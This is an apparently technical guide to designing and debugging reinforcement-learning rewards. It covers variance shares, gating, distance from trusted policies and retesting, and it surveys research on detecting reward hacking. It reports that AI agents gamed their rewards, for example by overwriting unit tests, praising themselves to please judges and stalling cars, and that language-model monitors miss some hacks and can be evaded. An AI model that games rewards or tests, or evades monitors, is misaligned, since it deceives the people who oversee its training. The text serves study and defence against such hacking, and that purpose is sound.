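A reward term affects training through the differences it creates between episodes' returns. Many algorithms compare each episode's return with an average and make the actions in above-average episodes more likely. A term that adds 5 to every episode's return also adds 5 to the average, so it doesn't change the comparison.

Suppose the task reward varies across episodes with a standard deviation of 0.05. An auxiliary term has a weight of only 0.1, but it varies with a standard deviation of 2 before weighting, and so 0.2 after. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent terms add up:

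0.05² + (0.1 × 2)² = 0.0025 + 0.04 = 0.0425

The auxiliary term supplies 0.04/0.0425, or about 94 percent, of the variance in the total reward, so it determines most of the update even though its weight is 0.1 and the task term's is 1. The total reward has a correlation of 0.24 with the task reward. If both are normally distributed, an episode with an above-average total has only a 58 percent chance of an above-average task reward. An auxiliary weight of 0.025 would give the two terms equal shares of the variance.

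Terms often depend on each other, in which case the engineer can calculate the shares from covariances:

share of a term = Cov(weighted term, total reward) / Var(total reward)

The shares add up to 100 percent, but a single share can be negative. If the two terms above had a correlation of −0.5, the auxiliary term's share would be 108 percent and the task reward's would be −8 percent. Episodes with a higher total would then tend to have a lower task reward, which is a reason to investigate even if the task metric has not yet fallen.

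Each term's share of the reward variance also changes during training. If the robot delivers with probability p, its delivery reward of 10 has a variance of 100p(1 − p). Suppose the number of new cells it visits has a standard deviation of 10, so that the novelty bonus of 0.5 per cell has a variance of 25. If we ignore the other reward terms and any correlation between these two, delivery accounts for 50 percent of the variance when the robot succeeds half the time, but only 4 percent when it succeeds 1 percent or 99 percent of the time. A robot that has almost mastered the task may start to wander, because its episodes now differ mainly in how many new cells it visits.

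Verma also warns that a high-variance term can dominate a summed reward even when its weight is small. Rescaling every term to the same variance is a poor remedy because it gives a minor penalty as much influence as the task, and it performed worse in Verma's experiments.

The variance share is only a rough guide to where training is heading. If a term varies for reasons the policy can't affect, its effects on individual updates tend to cancel out over time, so it slows learning without pulling the policy in a particular direction. A term with a large share of the variance and a steadily rising average is more worrying.

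### A search agent that lost accuracy

Verma describes a real case in which the reward and the task split. The agent was a language model with 4 billion parameters that answered questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Its reward was a weighted sum of five components:

reward = correctness + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × searches − w₃ × repeated searches − w₄ × malformed commands

Correctness measured how much the answer's words overlapped with those of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grounding measured how much the answer's words overlapped with the passages the agent had retrieved. The grounding reward and the three penalties applied whether or not the answer was right.

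The next table gives Verma's timeline. Exact match is the percentage of held-out questions for which the agent's answer matched the reference exactly, averaged over several question sets.

| Training step | Training reward | Exact match | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8 | Grounding improving, searches under control |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9 | Grounding about 88 percent, about one search per question |
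| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Answers became very long and hit the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | The same, after a doubling of the length limit |

The book is inconsistent about step 1,302. In its text, the reward was still climbing at that step while accuracy fell, but in its timeline, accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000 and the reward collapsed at 1,302. The text also describes an agent that learned to search a lot, while the timeline gives about one search per question. The timeline seems more plausible about the searches, since searching once keeps two of the penalties low and still provides a passage to copy from. If its step numbers are also right, held-out accuracy gave about 300 steps' warning of the collapse.

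The team first blamed the length limit and doubled it, but the collapse came back. They then changed the reward so that the auxiliary terms counted only to the extent that the answer was correct, which is known as gating.

Verma concludes that changing the weights would only have moved the loophole. That is probably too strong, because small enough weights on the auxiliary terms can limit how much correctness an agent can sacrifice for a higher reward, as they did for the robot's checkpoint bonus. The auxiliary terms also seem to have helped. In a later comparison, an agent trained on correctness alone collapsed and the team stopped its run at about step 600, while an agent trained on the linear sum got worse but didn't collapse.

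All of this is one practitioner's account of a small number of runs. Verma estimates that reliably showing a five-point difference between two designs takes about 16 training runs of each.

The held-out test must also be large enough to detect a drop in performance. Distinguishing 26.8 percent from 19.9 percent at the 95 percent confidence level would take about 290 questions per test, or fewer if both tests used the same questions.

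### Reading the curves together

A flat reward can mean that the agent has stopped learning or that its progress doesn't show in the reward yet. In Verma's runs, the reward lagged behind the model's real ability by about 50 to 100 steps, so stopping after ten flat steps would have been too early. The lag will differ in other systems. The first three rows of the table follow Verma's advice, and the other two apply the same reasoning to failures of the delivery robot.

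| Reward | Held-out task metric | Other evidence | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Falling | An auxiliary term accounts for the rise | Hacking or displacement | Stop and read the highest-return episodes |
| Flat | Flat | Most groups of attempts at the same task earn identical rewards | The algorithm has no differences to learn from | Change the tasks or the reward |
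| Flat | Flat | Rewards still vary within groups | Progress may not show yet | Wait |
| Rising | Flat | The same metric is rising on training episodes | Shortcut learning | Test with misleading cues |
| Rising | Rising | Episodes are getting longer and paid events repeat | The agent farms first and then finishes the task | Penalise delay, or remove the repeated payment |

### Sudden changes in behaviour

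Task performance can drop suddenly, so monitoring for a gradual decline may not give enough warning. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID-19 outbreak, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They increased the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some environments they also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations. More capable agents earned a lower true reward in five of the nine cases, and the drop was sudden in four of those.

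In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true objective was to keep the average commute short, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic and slowed it slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars already on the highway, which were more numerous, no longer had to slow down. But the average commute became much longer because some cars never moved.

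Pan and colleagues found these sudden changes by comparing separately trained agents of different sizes. Their results suggest that testing a small agent is a poor guide to how a larger one will behave with the same reward, but they do not show that a single agent will change as abruptly during training. Longer training also caused problems in Riverraid, where an agent whose reward under-penalised jerky movement at first improved on the true reward and then got worse.

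The experiments also show that a strong positive correlation between the true and flawed rewards does not rule out hacking. In most of the tasks, this correlation held across a trained agent's episodes even when hacking had occurred. It compares episodes from one policy, whereas hacking lowers the true reward from one policy to the next. An engineer therefore has to track the level of the task metric over time as well as its correlation with the reward.

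Pan and colleagues then asked whether a detector could recognise a bad policy without seeing the true reward. They gave it a trusted policy with acceptable but not outstanding performance. At regular intervals during an episode, the detector calculated the distance between the trusted policy's action probabilities and the suspect policy's. It used either the average or the range of these distances as the suspect policy's score.

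The table gives results for one distance measure, the Hellinger distance. Each number is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge | Wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge | Measures speed only near the merge | 74.6% | 57.1% |
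| Highway merge | Speed instead of commute time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Road bottleneck | Wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19 response | Ignores political cost | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither version worked well on every task. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the problem easier. Of the 74 remaining policies, 38 were bad. The method also has an inherent weakness, because a policy that improves on the trusted one must act differently from it.

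### Automatic detectors

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built a separate detector for each of six kinds of hacking. The paper is an earlier version of the one on evaluator stress tests, whose list of categories appeared in the first section. They tested the detectors on agents trained with five algorithms in 15 environments, including three they designed to provoke hacking. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of hacks that the detector finds.

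| Detector | What sets it off | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | An unusual ratio of training reward to true reward | 82.3% | 87.1% |
| Reward tampering | Unusual reward statistics, such as sudden jumps | 72.1% | 74.8% |
| Proxy optimisation | A sharp fall in the correlation between the two rewards | 78.9% | 83.4% |
| Objective misalignment | Unusual sequences of actions | 77.6% | 81.2% |
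| Exploitation | Scores far outside the normal range | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Wireheading | Signs of interference with the reward code | 81.2% | 84.7% |
| All six combined | A weighted vote | 78.4% | 81.7% |

A simple threshold on the ratio of the two rewards did much worse, with a precision of 42.3 percent and recall of 65.1 percent. The detectors for specification gaming and proxy optimisation need the true reward, so they can't replace a task metric.

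Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes, agreeing closely, and judged 21.3 percent to be hacks. Shihab and colleagues labelled each of the other 13,091 episodes a hack if at least three of their detectors flagged it. Judging the detectors by their own labels would have been circular, so the published precision and recall use only the expert labels. The published figures imply that the combined detector flagged about 6 percent of the clean episodes. The paper gives two values for the combined detector's AUROC, 0.808 and 0.863.

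More recent work mostly uses language models as detectors. They read only the text of an episode, unlike methods that look inside a model. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 5,021 tasks and responses from six public datasets, with roughly equal numbers of hacks and clean responses. At the same threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of the clean responses and GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3 percent. The best AUROC was 0.962.

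The detectors did worse on long episodes in which a model used tools, which are also the most tedious for people to read. The four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of this kind than on the others, and their recall was about 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets also differ from the others in the kinds of hack they contain and how people labelled them, so tool use may not be the cause. A detector's score can vary just as much within one kind of task. In *hacktrace* (2026), a language-model monitor scored 0.995 out of 1 on programs written with read-only tests, but 0.672 on those written with editable tests.

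Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied when reward hacking begins. They trained a small language model with a reward from two judges. One scored answer quality, and the other added 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. Because they logged the two scores separately, they could date the start of hacking to the point where the bonus had grown and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. Hacking began in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478.

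Detectors then received only the questions, scoring criteria, answers and total scores. An agent that compared early answers with later ones found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking started was off by 20 steps on average. Two monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six runs. Self-praise can look harmless in one answer but becomes suspicious when it spreads from a few answers to most of them. The comparison left out the two runs without hacking, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

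### When most alarms are false

Hacks made up 21.3 percent of the episodes that Shihab and colleagues' experts labelled, about half of the data from Quan and colleagues, and 100 percent of the runs on which Wang and colleagues compared detectors. They may be far rarer in an ordinary training run, especially at the start, and when hacks are that rare, most alarms from even a good detector are false.

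Suppose a team checks 10,000 episodes. Like the combined detector, Detector A has a recall of 81.7 percent and flags 6.1 percent of clean episodes. Detector B flags 2.2 percent of clean episodes, as Gemini does. Its recall is 89 percent, roughly what Gemini's accuracy implies if half the responses were hacks.

| Episodes that are hacks | A: true alarms | A: false alarms | A: share false | B: true alarms | B: false alarms | B: share false |
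|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,085 | 305 | 7% | 4,450 | 110 | 2% |
| 21.3% | 1,740 | 479 | 22% | 1,896 | 173 | 8% |
| 1% | 82 | 603 | 88% | 89 | 218 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 609 | 99% | 9 | 220 | 96% |

If 1 percent of episodes are hacks, stopping the run at every alarm from detector A would be a mistake almost nine times out of ten. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hacks. Shihab and colleagues estimate that a stricter setting would raise precision to 85 or 90 percent on their data and lower recall to between 65 and 70 percent. If the two detectors made mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would leave about 73 true alarms and 13 false ones. However, detectors that read the same text will probably make some of the same mistakes.

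Tracking the share of episodes that a detector flags is often better than acting on single alarms. If hacking grows from 0.1 to 10 percent of episodes, the share flagged by detector A rises from about 6 to 14 percent. The hacking rate of the language model that learned to overwrite its LeetCode tests rose from 0.09 to 79 percent during training, which would be hard to miss in the flagged share. A rise can also mean that the agent has found an unfamiliar but legitimate strategy, so someone still has to read a sample of the flagged episodes.

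### Keeping a metric in reserve

A task metric is not part of the reward, but engineers use it to decide when to stop training, which version of the policy to keep and which reward weights to try next. Goodhart's law applies to these decisions too. After enough of them, the chosen policy may score highest on the metric without being the best at the task.

Some of this is luck. Suppose a team saves 20 versions of the robot's policy, each with a true delivery rate of 70 percent, and tests each on 36 deliveries. The best score will average about 84 percent. With 500 deliveries per test, it would average about 74 percent. Verma chose versions of the search agent using about 36 questions per dataset. One version scored 66.7 percent on one set of trivia questions, but only 55.6 percent on a 500-question test.

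Larger tests reduce this problem, but they don't help if the metric omits something important. If it counts deliveries but not damage, repeated selection can favour a robot that throws parcels at the door. Choosing among 20 versions still puts much less optimisation pressure on a metric than training on it for thousands of steps. The pressure is greatest when a team includes a detector's output in the reward. Pan and colleagues warn that the policy will then learn to evade the detector, so the detector has to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it.

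The usual reply is to keep a second metric in reserve, much as machine learning researchers choose between models on one set of examples and report results on another. The robot's team could select policies by delivery rate and reserve a survey of recipients in a few buildings that it never uses for training or selection. The team would decide in advance what survey result would block a release, and look at the survey only before a release. If it changes the robot because of the survey, later surveys of the same kind are less independent, and the team needs new buildings or a new measure.

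A reserved metric is most useful when it measures the task differently from the reward. Wang and colleagues tested, on three benchmarks, a model that had learned to praise itself. It scored lower than a model trained without the bonus on a strict instruction-following test (23.7 compared with 33.3) and on WritingBench (3.9 compared with 4.4). But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers (10.5 compared with 8.5), so a team that had reserved only that benchmark would have seen no sign of a problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may have favored the same features as the flawed reward.

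The test procedure also has to stay fixed. Verma reports two evaluations of the same search agent, both with 500 questions per dataset, that averaged 30.8 and 23.1 percent. Possible causes include different questions, a different description of the search tool and different rules for extracting the answer. The gap is larger than the fall in accuracy between steps 500 and 1,000, so a team that changed its test partway through a run could mistake the resulting change in score for hacking, or miss real hacking.

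## Changing a reward after a failure and testing the change

When the reward and the task metric diverge, engineers usually change a number in the reward, train again and see whether the agent behaves better. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 percent had used trial and error to design their latest reward. Their experiments suggest that this often produces a reward that suits only one training setup or doesn't describe the task.

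### Tuning the reward until the agent behaves

Booth and colleagues used a grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it cannot eat while thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks.

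A reward in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped the rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents per reward in each setup and ranked the rewards by the task metric, the number of steps without hunger. To compare algorithms, they used 107 expert-written rewards that all described the task correctly at least when the food and water were close together.

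The table compares how different setups rank the rewards. A correlation of 1 means that two setups rank the rewards identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

| Setups compared | Rewards | Rank correlation | Pairs of rewards in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | about 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | about 52% |
| Learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | about 56% |
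| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | about 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | about 57% |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 | 46 to 50% |

In most of these comparisons, the better of two rewards in one setup is also the better one in the other setup only about half the time. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since ten runs give only a rough estimate of how good a reward is, but noise cannot explain the largest differences. One reward gave −1 in every state except the one with neither hunger nor thirst, where it gave 0.1. In 1,000 further runs per setting, agents trained on it averaged about 6 steps without hunger per episode at γ = 0.99 and about 47 at γ = 0.8.

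Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Most were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so "expert" slightly overstates their experience. They each tried an average of 4.1 rewards. All but one added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

Of the 30 submitted rewards, 16 (53 percent) did not encode the task, because the best policy under them did worse on the task metric when the food and water were far apart. Booth and colleagues also checked for overfitting among the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them (68 percent) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for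 "clearly better" was only four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode, but some differences were much larger. One person discarded a reward that gave about 28 such steps with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that gave 0.2.

The main cause of the invalid rewards was that people scored each state by how good it seemed, while the algorithm adds the scores up. One participant gave 1 for having neither need, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for both. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the agent walks there without becoming thirsty, eats for five steps and then walks back thirsty and hungry:

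9 × 0.3 + 5 × 1 − 9 × 1 = −1.3

Drinking for the same 23 steps earns about 23 × 0.3 = 6.9, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat. In the study, 83 percent of participants reasoned about how good single states were, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

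Adding up the reward over whole episodes, as in the eight checks, would catch this mistake before training. Like Knox and colleagues, Booth and colleagues recommend keeping the reward that defines the task separate from the one that engineers tune to help an algorithm learn. Without that separation, comparisons between algorithms are also unreliable. If engineers tuned the reward with one version of an algorithm, a changed version may do worse only because the reward doesn't suit it.

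### Matching the repair to the fault

A designer who knows why an agent misbehaved can fix the cause, which may not be the reward. Verma's search agent, for example, kept failing questions that needed several searches because it ran out of turns. Raising the turn limit to four improved accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points.

If the reward is at fault, the evidence from logs and saved episodes usually points to one of a few repairs.

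| What the evidence shows | Repair | What the repair can break |
|---|---|---|
| The same event earns reward again and again | Reward it once per episode | Later events of that kind earn nothing, even if the task needs them |
| The agent overuses an action | Charge for the action | The agent may avoid it when it is useful |
| The agent learns as well without a term | Remove the term | Learning may slow down on harder versions of the task |
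| The agent collects auxiliary reward while failing the task | Gate the auxiliary terms on success | The agent learns nothing when every attempt fails |
| The reward is reliable only for familiar behaviour | Keep the policy close to a trusted one | The policy can't improve much on the trusted one |

Excluding the novelty bonus, driving straight to the door still earns 9 if the delivery robot receives its checkpoint bonus only once per episode. Circling for the whole episode earns −19 instead of 29. Circling and then delivering on the last move earns −9 instead of 36.

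However, a one-off reward can run out too early. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer suggests this as a reason one such reward did fairly poorly in KeyCorridor, which has several doors. The agent may have used up its door-opening reward on the first door it met, leaving no extra reward for opening the locked door. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

Penalizing an action requires choosing the size of the penalty. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each search subtracts 0.05, a search is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. When Verma's reward covered only correctness, the agent searched far more than necessary without becoming more accurate. That run also lacked the other auxiliary terms, and Verma paused at about step 250 the run that removed only the search penalty, so it is unclear how much the lack of a search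 penalty alone contributed. A penalty can also stop tampering, as the penalty of 0.1 per reset did in DoorKey.

Removing a term from a reward deserves more attention than it gets. Booth and colleagues compared 107 rewards across algorithms, and the best one for both PPO and A2C was the task metric alone, with no extra terms to guide the agent.

### Gating auxiliary terms on success

Suppose a language model's reward is 0.4 × correct + 0.6 × style, where correct is 0 or 1 and style runs from 0 to 1. A correct answer with a style score of 0.3 earns 0.4 + 0.18 = 0.58, while a wrong answer with perfect style earns 0.60. Gating multiplies the whole reward by correct, so the wrong answer now earns 0 and the correct one still earns 0.58.

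Lowering the weight on style to 0.4 would also rank every correct answer above every wrong one, but the model could still gain by giving up on hard questions. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and has a style score of 0.3 whether or not it succeeds. Trying then earns 0.6p + 0.12 on average, while a polished wrong answer earns 0.4, which is more whenever p is below about 0.47. With the gate, trying earns 0.72p on average and a polished wrong answer earns nothing, so trying is better whenever success is possible.

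Verma's search agent had a graded correctness score, here called F, instead of a simple right or wrong. The repaired reward was

reward = F + F × σ(F) × auxiliary terms

where σ is the same rising curve as in Advantage Modification. The multiplier F × σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 when F is 1. An answer that is nearly right therefore still earns something for being grounded in what the agent found. The weights still matter, though. If the auxiliary terms add up to 1, an answer with F = 0.5 earns 0.81, which is more than an answer with F = 0.7 and no auxiliary reward.

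Verma's auxiliary terms include penalties, and the gate cancels those too. A completely wrong answer earns 0 whether the agent searched once or twelve times. The designer can put the penalties outside the gate, but an agent that rarely succeeds may then learn to stop searching.

A gate also doesn't stop an agent from farming a bonus before it succeeds. If the robot's checkpoint bonus counts only after a delivery, circling until time runs out earns no bonus, but circling 45 times and then delivering still earns 36. The robot's designer needs to use the one-off bonus instead. Gating also increases the reward for fooling the correctness check. In the style example, passing the check adds 0.4 to the reward for a polished wrong answer without the gate and 1.0 with it.

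Gating does the most harm when the agent nearly always fails. If GRPO compares eight attempts at a problem and the success rate is 1 percent, all eight fail 92 percent of the time. Under a strict gate they all earn 0, and the algorithm learns nothing from them. This happens 43 percent of the time at a success rate of 10 percent, and only 6 percent at a success rate of 30 percent. ELLA lets agents keep their bonuses in failed episodes for the same reason. Verma recommends starting with worked examples, partial credit or easier problems, and adding the gate once the agent succeeds reasonably often.

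The case for gating depends more on this arithmetic than on experiments. Verma reports that the gated reward stopped the hacking and that an ungated version did worse, but these results come from one author's runs. The tests of individual auxiliary terms are also incomplete. For example, the test without the grounding reward ran out of memory at about step 618.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

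Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking using the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which depends only on behaviour the reference policy produces. If a robot's trusted reference policy circles the checkpoint in 1 percent of its episodes, the correlation can be high even though the proxy badly overvalues circling. The designer can limit the damage by keeping the new policy close to the reference policy.

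A short calculation shows how close it has to be. Measure the true return X and the proxy return Y in standard deviations above the trusted policy's average. If their correlation over the trusted policy's episodes is r, then

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true return. Let q be the probability of an episode under the trusted policy and p its probability under the new one. One measure of the distance between the policies is

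D = Σ (p − q)²/q

where the sum runs over all possible episodes. Moving to the new policy can raise the average of Z by at most √D. If r is positive, it follows that

average X ≥ (average Y − √(1 − r²) × √D)/r

With r = 0.8, the proxy gain must exceed 0.6 × √D to guarantee any true gain. The table shows how this margin depends on what changes, assuming the new policy differs only in how often it produces one kind of episode.

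| Change in how often a behaviour occurs | D | Proxy gain needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| From 40% to 60% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| From 1% to 5% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| From 1% to 20% | 3.65 | 1.15 |

The distance from the trusted policy grows quickly when a rare behaviour becomes common, which is also when the old correlation is least informative. Designers often subtract a distance penalty from the reward. To know r, they have to measure the true return on a sample of the trusted policy's episodes. The method is a poor choice if the trusted policy already hacks the reward, because staying close to it preserves the hack.

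### Revising the reward during training

Some reward faults appear only after training has changed the policy, so *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the reward during training. It trains small language models on writing and roleplay, where no program can check whether an answer is right, so another language model scores the answers against written criteria.

Every five training steps, a separate language model, the designer, reads recent answers along with their scores from each part of the reward. It identifies the main fault and proposes several changes, which can be to the criteria, the scoring method (such as replacing a grade with a checklist or with deductions for specific flaws), or the way the scores combine. It also has a table that matches faults to repairs, such as adding a narrow penalty for a rare hack that scores highly or removing a criterion that duplicates another.

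The system then scores the same recent answers with the current reward and with each proposed one. It rejects a proposal that fails to run, clearly worsens any of several reliability measures, or brings the scores so close together that training has little to compare. If no proposal is an improvement, the reward stays as it is. One accepted change in a writing run made placeholder text and unsupported detail score lower. On 48 answers to 12 prompts, it slightly increased the standard deviation of the scores, from 0.067 to 0.073.

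Li and colleagues defined the hacks to look for before comparing methods, and the auditing was blind. The table also gives quality scores, averaged over three language-model judges.

| Reward | Hacking rate, writing | Hacking rate, roleplay | Quality, writing | Quality, roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 7.7% | 6.1% | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| RLAIF, fixed criteria for each task | 13.8% | 7.4% | 56.3 | 59.9 |
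| RaR, fixed criteria for each prompt | 14.7% | 8.5% | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| RLER, adds criteria during training | 11.0% | 9.6% | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| OpenRS, criteria from comparing answers | 10.1% | 8.8% | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| EvoRS | 6.5% | 5.3% | 57.0 | 65.7 |

Only EvoRS lowered the hacking rate below that of the untrained model. All the trained models had a weak penalty for moving away from a reference model, but this did not prevent hacking under the other rewards. EvoRS's gain over the next-best method is small in writing quality but substantial in roleplay.

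Li and colleagues also trained a model on the final EvoRS reward from the start. It scored 60.6 for roleplay quality, about the same as before training. They conclude that the reward has to change along with the policy. The result is also consistent with what Booth and colleagues found, since a reward fitted to the late stages of one run may not suit another run or an earlier stage. A team should therefore not assume that a repaired reward will work when training restarts from the beginning.

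Keeping the current reward when the evidence is weak also seems to help. Without the option to reject every proposal, roleplay quality fell from 65.7 to 63.9. With the full procedure, each writing step took 57 percent longer than with RLAIF's fixed criteria. Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works for agents that use tools.

Replay takes little compute, so the robot's designer can use it without the rest of EvoRS to rescore saved episodes and check that circling now ranks below delivering. But replay shows only how the new reward scores old behaviour, so the designer has to train the agent again to find out what it will do to earn the new reward.

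### Retesting the changed reward

Fixing a reward function can create a new loophole. To give the checkpoint bonus only once, the robot's program has to record which bonuses it has already given. If a restart erases that record along with the table of visited cells, the robot can bump the charging dock to trigger a restart and then collect the bonus again. Each bonus adds 1 to the return and each move subtracts 0.1, so repeating the trip increases the return if it takes fewer than ten moves. The designer therefore has to repeat the checks on paper and update the list of the reward function's inputs before training again.

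After that, the changed reward needs at least four kinds of training test.

| Retest | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| New random seeds | The reward did well by luck |
| Another algorithm, or different settings | The reward suits only the setup in which engineers tuned it |
| A longer run and longer episodes | The agent finds the hack late, or a small bonus adds up to more than the task reward |
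| An exploit that was absent before | The reward worked only because nothing tested that weakness |

Extreme results tend to shrink when repeated with new seeds, as happened with the best of the robot's 20 saved policies. Booth and colleagues found one reward that gave an average of about 46 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C, over ten runs each. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 and 3, so the difference was real but much smaller than it first appeared.

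Metoyer's search for a good internal reward in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* had the same problem. Agents were rewarded for relieving four simulated needs, which were linked to seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and operating a door or box. Each need had a weight, a rate of growth and an amount of relief, so each version of the reward was defined by twelve numbers. Metoyer tried 120 random sets of these numbers and 120 chosen by CMA-ES, a search method that concentrates later candidates around earlier successes. Metoyer used each set to train agents on DoorKey and UnlockPickup, two MiniGrid tasks that involve a key and a door, with three seeds per task.

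The score, from 0 to 1, was the average success rate throughout training, which Metoyer calls the mean training-curve area. The three best CMA-ES rewards all scored higher than the three best random ones. On ten new seeds per task, these CMA-ES rewards all scored lower than before, the random ones all scored higher, and the order of the two groups reversed. Lucky seeds in the first test may explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but not why the random scores rose, so the new seeds may also have differed in difficulty.

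Metoyer then compared the better reward from each search with three alternatives, using 20 new seeds per task. One of the tasks, a harder version of KeyCorridor, was not used in the search.

| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Task reward and novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best reward from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
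| Best reward from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The CMA-ES reward transferred to KeyCorridor better than the random-search reward or either baseline, although only 4 of its 20 agents reached a 90 percent success rate. All 20 agents trained with the hand-designed reward reached that rate, but in KeyCorridor this reward counted only picking up the key and opening the locked door. When it used general events in UnlockPickup, it did much worse than both searched rewards. These results cover only one new task and one PPO configuration, so the CMA-ES reward would still need testing with another algorithm.

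The retest should run past the point at which the original failure appeared. Verma's search agent showed no obvious problem at step 500 but had lost accuracy by step 1,000, so a 500-step retest would not have revealed the fault in the reward. Episodes in the retest should also be at least as long as those the agent will have in deployment.

Finally, Metoyer tested the CMA-ES reward against a new exploit by retraining agents in DoorKey with a free action that reset all four needs. The mean area under the training curve fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 to 4 out of 20. The task reward alone had scored 0.286 on other seeds, so with the reset available, the internal reward appeared to be worse than having no internal reward.

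Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9 percent of steps, less often than if they had chosen actions at random, and their policies remained fairly random. The agents in Metoyer's earlier experiments did not press it constantly either. Metoyer had predicted the collapse before this test because the reset would immediately give the agent about 0.64, the most that this internal reward could give in an episode.

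The search could not have favoured a reward that withstood the reset button, because none of the search environments contained one. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used to select a reward. The designer should also reserve at least one exploit for the final test, since a reward chosen to withstand a reset button may still fail when the agent finds another way to change its needs.
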